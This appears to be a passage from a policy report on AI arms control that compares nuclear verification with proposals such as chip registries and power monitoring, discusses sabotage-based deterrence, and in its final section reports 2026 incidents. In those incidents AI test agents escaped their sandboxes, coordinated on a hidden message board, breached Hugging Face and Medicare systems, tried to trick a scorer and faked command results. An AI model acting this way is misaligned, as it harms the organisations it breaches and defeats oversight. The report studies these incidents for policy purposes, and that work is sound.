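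Other states can detect a nuclear test. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days of the 1949 Soviet test, and scientists could confirm that a bomb had exploded. No comparable event marks the point at which an AI model becomes dangerous, so negotiators use the size of the training run as a proxy for danger. Daley defends this as a short-term measure, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. He also expects the measure to become less reliable, because a model can gain abilities without a new training run by computing for longer when it answers a question, and better methods could let a permitted run produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent.

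The last difference is how well the makers understand their product. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Researchers are studying what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept. Two delegations could agree on how a model behaved in a test and still disagree about what it will do next.

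### Why the Baruch Plan failed

For a short time after Hiroshima, the United States considered giving up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. The physicist Niels Bohr had already urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous nuclear plants. This would have made cheating easy to recognise, because any national enrichment plant would have been a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

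Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June, adding punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, answered that all existing bombs should be banned and destroyed first. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and the proposal was effectively dead by the end of the year.

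Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz reviews, attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Because the Soviets feared permanent American dominance, Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to reject any AI proposal that would lock in one country's lead. A freeze on the size of training runs could do this today, because it would hold both countries where they are, with American companies ahead and Chinese companies still cut off from the best chips. One failed plan cannot prove a general rule, but a delegation can still consider whether it would sign its own proposal if its country were behind.

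### What made later limits checkable

Later negotiators succeeded by limiting things they could measure, a lesson they learned partly from a failure in 1963. Early that year, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that these numbers reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate and had no scientific basis. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

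The first agreement to limit missiles, in 1972, used no inspectors. It capped launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Inspectors at factory gates under the 1987 treaty had a harder task, because the treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built a detector that let inspectors tell the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads, without opening a missile.

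New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, combined these methods. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when they moved missiles, and could make up to 18 inspections a year. During some inspections, the hosts covered each warhead so inspectors could count them without learning their design.

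New START's verification methods worked, but they were not enough to keep the treaty in force. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Solving the technical problems of verifying an AI agreement will not, by itself, give either government a reason to stay in it.

### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

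Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and identified three tasks: keeping known chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as limits get lower, because it depends on telling a small data centre from any other building.

**Chip registries.** A registry would record where every advanced chip is and who owns it. This is feasible for new chips because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work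 could account for most of the rest but would still leave around a million untraced, enough for ten clusters of the size in the example above. Scher and Thiergart said in June 2025 that secure ways for chips to report their own location were at least two years off. Until then, people have to check the chips' locations in person.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets out the most demanding version of data-centre inspection. Its parties would accept continuous checks at every declared cluster, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the checks could not show what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, where an inspector might learn how fast a rival can build models.

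Devices outside a data centre could replace some of the visitors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect AI training. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Power use does not follow this rhythm when chips are answering users' questions. In simulations, the method caught nearly every undisguised training run. The only disguise that often worked required about two to four times as much computation to train the same model. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other computing work with a similar rhythm can set off false alarms.

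**On-chip mechanisms.** A chip could keep a cryptographically signed record of its work, so that nobody could alter the record unnoticed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, think this would give the clearest view of how chips are used. It would also require each country to trust chips from the other's suppliers. That is difficult, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) in *Verification for International AI Governance*, because a new mechanism might contain a hidden function, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. New chips would also need several years to replace a meaningful share of the old ones, though some current chips already have security features that could help. Harack and colleagues think devices attached to the network cables would be quicker to introduce.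 The two sides could build them together with older technology, perhaps within months. Baker and colleagues caution that such devices still pose unsolved technical and security problems.

**Monitoring by intelligence services.** Spies and satellites don't need a rival's permission, so they are the main check on what it has left out of its declarations. They can reveal a new power line or a large chip purchase, but they cannot reliably show what computations a data centre runs. A determined state could also hide the site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but that the cost and constant repairs would make this worthwhile only for concealment. A data centre hidden in a mine would be easier to repair. Evidence from spying is also hard to use in public, because other countries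 cannot check it and showing it may expose the source.

Baker and colleagues recommend combining several methods so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. They also include whistleblower protection programmes and staff interviews, which need little new technology but depend on someone being willing to talk or unable to lie. Their paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and many of the devices it describes do not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then.

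Better monitoring tools may not make agreement more likely. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying makes a state restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt, and opponents at home use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks. AI can make this worse, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Inspections also require governments willing to make accusations. AMC Insights (2026) observes that states have tended not to demand special inspections when a great power backed the suspect, and proposes that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically.

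Some sceptics reject AI arms control altogether. The American think tank NIPP (2026) claims that Beijing wants it because American courts would enforce an agreement in the United States, while the Communist Party would make sure that China ignored it. NIPP compares this with Soviet conduct during the Cold War. The claim is a prediction about China's intentions and does not show that checks on compliance would fail. But the legal systems do differ, which is a reason to prefer checks that do not depend on a Chinese court or whistleblower.

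### What the research on the nuclear analogy shows

Hatz sorted the 43 works in her 2025 review into four problem areas. The first is the early years of nuclear technology, including attempts to keep fission research secret. Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even wartime secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind. The second is strategy between rival powers, including deterrence by sabotage. The third is international institutions and agreements, and the fourth is the lessons of nuclear power stations for domestic safety rules. The works on domestic safety are the most optimistic, perhaps because a regulator doesn't need a rival's consent.

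Much of the work on institutions discusses an "IAEA for AI", but most authors who examine the idea find serious problems with it. The IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and governments do not agree on AI's dangers as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima. Some propose borrowing separate functions from several bodies, including those for aviation and climate science. Others would start with chips, because they are scarce. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that verifying AI agreements could become as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if states concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

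Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are not alike. It offers a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and stability, and warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. It also makes bold ideas respectable, since serious people once proposed putting atomic energy under international ownership. This is a fair answer to critics who want to drop the comparison, but the critics still have a good point, because none of these uses gives a negotiator a text to copy. The comparison can help a delegation prepare, but the delegation still has to test each clause of an agreement against the differences in the first table.

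### Nuclear tools a delegation can reuse

Advance notice is the easiest tool to adapt. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, which made launches less alarming without limiting either side's arsenal. Daley outlines an AI version in which each side would declare training runs above a certain size before starting them. He expects it to appeal only if neither side thinks a short lead would bring lasting dominance. Klyman and Piliero draw on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricts how warships behave near each other but does not limit their number. Rules about conduct stay useful when the technology changes, so they suit AI better than rules about particular models. The planned incident channel is a counterpart to the 1963 hotline.

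Exchanges of data can also carry over, if they start with civilian sites. Each government could declare its largest data centres and the number of chips in them, and the other could check the figures against satellite images and factory records. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, which would make later inspections easier to accept. Those inspections could follow the example of New START, where warheads are covered so that inspectors learn the one fact the agreement requires and as little else as possible. Daley calls this filterability and says that nobody has yet shown it can work for AI against a determined state.

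Some nuclear arms control tools do not work for AI. Inspectors cannot count models as they count warheads. A ceiling on training runs cannot stay fixed for decades like the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold for highly enriched uranium, so any agreement with such a ceiling needs a date for revising it. Proposals for international ownership of nuclear technology failed even when only one country had the bomb, and international ownership of AI would now mean taking over some of the world's most valuable companies.

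Joint experiments are worth starting before any of this is settled. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests drew on its work. AI engineers would have to move much faster, but they could begin with a small computing cluster that holds no secrets. One team would try to hide a training run on it while the other tried to detect the run from the cluster's power use, and then they would switch roles.

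## The fear of falling behind, and sabotage as a deterrent

A government that cannot check how far a rival's AI has advanced has to guess, and a wrong guess could start a war. The guess matters most if the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive lead, one its rivals could never close. No state has such a lead today, and perhaps none ever will.

### How a lead could become decisive

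The process would begin with AI speeding up AI research. AI agents already do important engineering work at the companies that build them, which Rendall and colleagues see as arguably an early stage. Strategists worry more about AI systems doing the research entirely by themselves, with each generation designing the next. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call this an "intelligence recursion" in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

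Faster research would then widen the lead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has imagined doing a decade of research in a year. At that speed, a rival six months behind would lack what now takes five years to achieve. China's lag of several months might therefore matter far more during a recursion than it does now.

The leading state could turn better AI into military and economic power by using automated scientists to develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the ability to keep developing new weapons faster than anyone else would matter more than any single weapon. Economic growth might speed up too. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down.

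By this point the rival would see that it was losing its chance to act. It can still disrupt a project that depends on human engineers and vulnerable data centres, but it may be unable to disrupt one defended by superintelligent systems. American promises of restraint would not reassure China much. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once it had a decisive lead.

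Every step of this argument is open to doubt. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that AI progress from 2022 to 2025 was steady enough for China to stay close behind, and that a lagging state might steal the leader's model. Better technology also doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Nor did the United States use its early nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union.

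States have gone to war before to stop a rival from overtaking them, but Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Fear of falling behind could also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because of the island's chip factories.

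### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A lead in AI over a nuclear power is not decisive while that power can still retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than who wins the AI race. If it survives, the winner will not rule the world, though it could win more proxy wars. If the United States came second, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still defend its own territory.

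In March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described on the podcast 80,000 Hours three ways to defeat a second-strike capability: destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links between its leaders and those weapons, or shoot down the missiles that survive. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the main obstacle has been cost, and that a large AI lead could remove it by the mid-2030s.

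Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect wakes. Pimpale expects AI to make large fleets of such satellites affordable, along with underwater drones to follow whatever they find. The defender could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines underwater. It might be enough for one submarine to escape, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, but never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

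AI has a better chance against the mobile missiles that Russia and China carry on trucks. It is well suited to spotting a truck in a huge collection of satellite images, and finding the trucks would greatly reduce the area an attacker had to bombard. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks and move the real ones at night, all without advanced AI.

Missile defence is difficult because interceptors have less than 30 minutes to stop missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, some accompanied by decoys. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so adding missiles is cheaper than stopping them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while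 the lagging state's missiles still cost $1 million, defence would become the cheaper side.

Pimpale's evidence does not clearly support such a large fall in price. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend roughly 50% to 70% of their money on research and administration. If AI did all that work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Larger savings would have to come from manufacturing. Pimpale does expect some savings there, because much of the price of a specialised part covers its design and testing.

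A defender would also need many interceptors for each missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the same question, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18, because it could not know the launch site in advance. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost $160 million.

The effect of AI on nuclear command systems is the hardest to predict. Winter-Levy thinks AI-assisted hacking might delay an order to retaliate, which would give an attacker more time to find missile-carrying submarines and trucks. But an attacker cannot rehearse on the real network, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may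 order retaliation if an attack has destroyed the country.

The United States and China will probably keep their second-strike capability against each other. An attacker would need several untested systems to work almost perfectly at the same moment, and the defender can keep adding ways for them to fail. According to the essay on the second strike, China is also likely to keep its deterrent because it has its own AI industry and can use the time its nuclear weapons give it to improve its defences. The essay gives a less confident forecast for Russia, which has many warheads but little advanced AI, and describes the smaller nuclear powers as the most exposed.

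The main reason to doubt this conclusion is how quickly a breakthrough could come. A shield of satellites takes years to build, and rivals can watch it going up, but software that finds more in the images a state already collects could arrive quickly and without their knowledge. Fear of such a breakthrough alone might lead states to build more warheads, keep missiles ready to launch on warning or let junior commanders fire them. Each step would make a state harder to disarm but would also increase the danger of accidental war.

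### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using states' temptation to attack each other's AI projects as a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they define mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. The sabotage could range from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. A state that expected to lose its project this way would have less reason to make the bid.

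The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state threatens to act before its rival's project succeeds, not to retaliate afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this approach with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

MAIM is both a prediction that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they should. Delaney splits the prediction into three steps, giving a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but even a 25% chance would justify preparing for this outcome.

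The recommendation is to make sabotage less likely to lead to war. The two sides would discuss red lines, agree on ways to inspect each other's projects, and build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting those data centres so heavily that the other side decided it had to strike early.

### Objections to MAIM

A state cannot time its sabotage well if it does not know how far its rival's AI has advanced. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could miss a real advance or mistake normal work for a threat. Even an accurate count of chips and data centres probably wouldn't show how capable the resulting models will be. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja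 reply that most projections allow months or years, and that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. Poor visibility would be dangerous without MAIM, but a false alarm is more dangerous if a government has already prepared its sabotage and promised to use it.

The red lines are also unclear, because a company can hand its research over to AI gradually, and no single step may seem worth a confrontation. Hendrycks and Khoja would say a line had clearly been crossed if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help. They add that vague threats can also work, since the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. The comparison is imperfect, because a laboratory could automate its research out of sight, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout.

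Other critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because sabotage only delays a project. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues point out that a state which halts its programme voluntarily loses about as much as one whose rival sabotages it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection and might steer it towards less risky research. A delay could also greatly help a rival that is only a few months behind. Six months might be enough for China to catch up, provided the Americans did not sabotage its projects in return.

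A determined state could spread its AI training across many sites or move it underground. Wildeford and Delaney think this would make the project harder to find and destroy. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and that moving or protecting them would slow the work. The reply is convincing as long as the most capable models need clusters too large to hide.

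The most serious objection is that the threat of sabotage could cause the war it is meant to prevent. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would risk a cyberattack on an American AI project, let alone a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a bid for total dominance an act of war, and expect other governments to agree as they recognise the danger. Until then, most governments would see sabotage as a foreign state attacking a company for training a model. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

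### An illustrative decision

A simple calculation shows why a mistake about a rival's progress matters so much. Sabotage pays if:

(chance that the rival's project succeeds) × (chance that sabotage stops it) × (loss if it succeeds) > expected cost of retaliation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 points if its rival gained a decisive lead, that sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the rival's project, and that the expected loss from retaliation is 15 points. Whether the state chooses sabotage then depends on how likely it thinks the project is to succeed.

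| Estimated chance of success | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost of retaliation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 15 | Hold back |
| 20% | 10 | 15 | Hold back |
| 30% | 15 | 15 | Break even |
| 50% | 25 | 15 | Sabotage |
| 80% | 40 | 15 | Sabotage |

If the true chance is 10%, the state should hold back. But suppose its analysts see a huge new data centre, don't realise that it will mostly answer customers' questions, and put the chance at 50%. Sabotage then appears to gain 10 points, when it really loses 10. The opposite mistake, estimating 20% when the truth is 50%, also loses 10 points, because the state holds back when sabotage would have gained 10. Mistaking 50% for 80% doesn't change the decision, since both figures are above the break-even point.

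If sabotage had only a 20% chance of stopping the project, the state would have to be more than 75% sure that the project would succeed before acting. If the expected harm from retaliation rose to 60 points, sabotage with a 50% chance of working would not be worthwhile even if the project were certain to succeed. A rival that knew this would not believe a threat of sabotage. No government could measure these quantities this precisely, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that the rival might respond to the threat by hiding its project or rushing to finish it.

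### What talks could do

Talks could start with red lines, the activities that would alarm each government most, such as AI systems conducting large-scale research without human direction. Each government could also say what it would do first if it suspected its rival of crossing one, such as ask for an explanation within a few days. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, expects both official and unofficial talks to refine these lines as the technology changes. Starting with unofficial talks is safer, because a government that announces a line may feel obliged to act when its rival crosses it.

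The two sides could also share signs of progress. A state only has to show its rival that a decisive lead is too unlikely to justify sabotage, which it can do without revealing exactly how advanced its programme is. Advance notice of large training runs would help, and so would evidence that people still direct the research, if the rival could check it. Pimpale warns that a leading state has no reason to join a treaty that benefits only the state behind it, but the leader has something to gain from correcting false alarms because its data centres are the likely target of a mistaken attack.

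Finally, each side could promise not to carry out certain attacks. The first promise should cover nuclear command and early-warning systems, because interfering with them could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Even supporters of MAIM could accept this, since states can sabotage AI projects without attacking those systems. A promise never to attack data centres would be harder to obtain, because MAIM relies partly on the threat of such attacks.

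Governments can also make sabotage less tempting by being careful about what they say in public. Lalwani advises caution about public claims that a country must be first to build advanced AI. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese planner who took him literally would expect coming second to be very harmful to China.

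## AI systems that act without orders, compared with cyber operations

Sabotage begins with an order from a government, but in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without being told to, and their developers sometimes took weeks to notice. Rival states have little experience of discussing such events. One precedent is the Morris worm of 1988, an American student's experiment that copied itself far faster than he intended and disabled thousands of computers. The worm could use only the few methods he had given it, whereas an AI agent that meets an obstacle can look for another method.

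### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using versions with fewer safeguards than customers get. It did not intend to release the main model. The agents were supposed to work without internet access on 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents stuck on these tasks found ways to contact one another and reach the internet, then searched other companies' computers for answers.

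One of those companies was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents were running commands on its servers by 11 July. Over the next few days, they spread to dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents' most common reason for joining was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. This was pointless because most of them already had the answers, and OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they expected.

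No person ordered the attack, but one agent gave something like an order. Although another agent had noted that it should not harm real systems, it carried on after a message on the board said "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own systems on 20 July, after an alert about them, and publicly admitted its role the next day, ten days after the break-in began. OpenAI could have acted sooner, because one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what this meant.

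The Australian government waited much longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, failed, and broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

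In another case, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down. On 5 September, the day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

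Other break-ins began with badly prepared tests. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, the security company Irregular invented a test target whose name happened to belong to a real website. The test was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model attacked the real site. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported that month in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest breach therefore became public three to four months after it happened.

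By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had rated two new incidents "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The 44 include cases in which agents faked results or acted against their users' intentions, so not all were break-ins.

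Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. The independent investigators of the July attack took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. But almost everything they saw came from a single week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the extent of the damage. Two rival governments would find it hard to arrange even that much access.

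### Five differences from a state's cyber operation

| Question | State cyber operation | AI agent acting without orders |
|---|---|---|
| What was the intent? | A government chose the target and the purpose | The agent was pursuing a task, perhaps a harmless one |
| Who did it? | Investigators look for a known group of hackers | Investigators must find the model, its operator and any instructions |
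| Did the state know? | At least part of the government did | The government may know less than the victim |
| Can the state stop it? | Yes, usually by recalling its own hackers | Only through the company, if the company still has control |
| What is a denial worth? | Very little | It may be true, but the victim cannot easily check |

**Intent.** An AI agent can be dangerous without intending harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report on the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the US-China incident channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm. In an interview with VOA, he gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such an accident would endanger patients as much as a government's deliberate attack on the hospital.

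**Attribution.** Investigators often identify state hackers by comparing their tools, servers and working hours with those in earlier attacks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events involving the July agents, but the company still could not tell which model was behind them. Identifying the model would not have shown who was responsible either. In November 2025 Anthropic said that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its own model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. An attack by an American company's model can therefore be an American accident or a Chinese operation, and anyone may be running an open-weight model.

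A government may not know that a company's AI agents have carried out a break-in. Suppose Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, and Beijing had asked Washington about the break-in on 17 July. American officials could honestly have said that they knew of no such operation. The company whose agents had done it did not discover their role for another three days.

A government can tell its own hackers to stop, but to stop a company's AI agents, it has to find the company, and the company has to find the agents. OpenAI removed its agents' first message board in early July while dealing with the security problem, and the agents had built another by 8 July. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing works only while the agents run on computers the company controls.

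During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane got lost on a flight to the North Pole and strayed over the Soviet Union. Khrushchev complained that his forces could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy expressed regret and promised precautions, and the crisis ended without further trouble over the flight. His explanation was believable partly because the plane was alone and left without attacking, as a lost pilot would. An AI agent that steals passwords and moves from server to server behaves much as a spy would, so a state would probably find it harder to convince a rival that the agent had acted without orders.

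Apologies have worked so far because the victims were friendly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, accepted that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, although the two companies' first accounts of how the agents got in differed materially. A rival state could interpret such a discrepancy as a lie.

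International law doesn't settle who should apologise when an AI agent escapes from a company's test and causes damage. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for a private group's acts if the group follows the state's instructions or is under its direction or control. An escaped agent meets neither condition, so a government could say that it regrets the damage but is not responsible for it, which the victim's government may find worse than no answer.

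### Why a true denial is harder to believe

As more companies run AI agents, more of the intrusions into a rival's networks will be accidents, and governments that deny ordering them will more often be telling the truth. But a government that did order an intrusion will also deny it, and it now has a long list of real accidents to cite.

A government might be more credible when it calls an intrusion an accident if it reports the intrusion before the victim finds it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ministry thinks 20 out of every 100 intrusions from its rival's territory are accidents. If the rival denies all 100, the ministry learns nothing from the denials and should still put the chance that any one intrusion was an accident at 20%. Now suppose the rival reports 60% of its accidents before the victim finds them, but only 5% of its deliberate operations, because a warning usually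 ends an operation. The ministry would receive 12 reports about accidents and 4 about operations, so a reported intrusion would have a 75% chance of being an accident.

An early warning is therefore much stronger evidence than a later denial, but states could abuse it by giving false warnings. If the rival reported 30% of its operations as accidents, the ministry would receive 24 false reports along with the 12 true ones, and the chance that a report was true would fall to a third.

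A state could use an AI accident as cover. Its spies could run an operation through a company's test system and, if caught, let the company apologise. It could delay a warning until it had copied what it wanted. After a real accident, it could read whatever the agent had brought back before telling anyone. Covert sabotage of a rival's AI project, the first step on the escalation ladder that supporters of MAIM describe, would be especially easy to pass off as the work of a stray agent, since agents in tests already attack AI companies.

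The cover story depends on the company's staff keeping the secret, and the choice of targets might expose it. Agents looking for test answers have a reason to access Hugging Face but not a submarine yard's systems, and a series of supposed accidents that all hit military suppliers would soon look deliberate. The victim can also compare the company's records with its own. The company's records are imperfect evidence, because agents had faked the results of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined. Greenblatt describes the fakes they saw as easy-to-notice tests, but a suspicious government could still cite them as a reason to reject the rest of the records.

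### What cyber diplomacy achieved

In 2015, a UN expert group agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour online, and that December the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Two of the norms fit AI accidents badly because they cover only intentional or knowing conduct. Under these norms, states should not carry out or support cyber activity that *intentionally* damages critical infrastructure, or *knowingly* let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts online. When an AI agent strays from a company's test and causes damage, nobody intended the damage and the government usually doesn't know about it, so the state has usually broken neither norm. A third norm is more useful. Under it, states should respond to requests for help in curbing malicious activity that comes from their territory and targets another state's critical infrastructure.

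The norms include no penalties for breaking them. In the same month as the General Assembly's vote, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A new expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017, though all UN members endorsed the 2015 norms again in 2021.

President Obama and President Xi made a narrower promise in September 2015 that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies' benefit. The accord did not cover ordinary espionage, including the theft of some 21.5 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials had blamed on China that summer. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity and to set up a hotline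 for unresolved cases.

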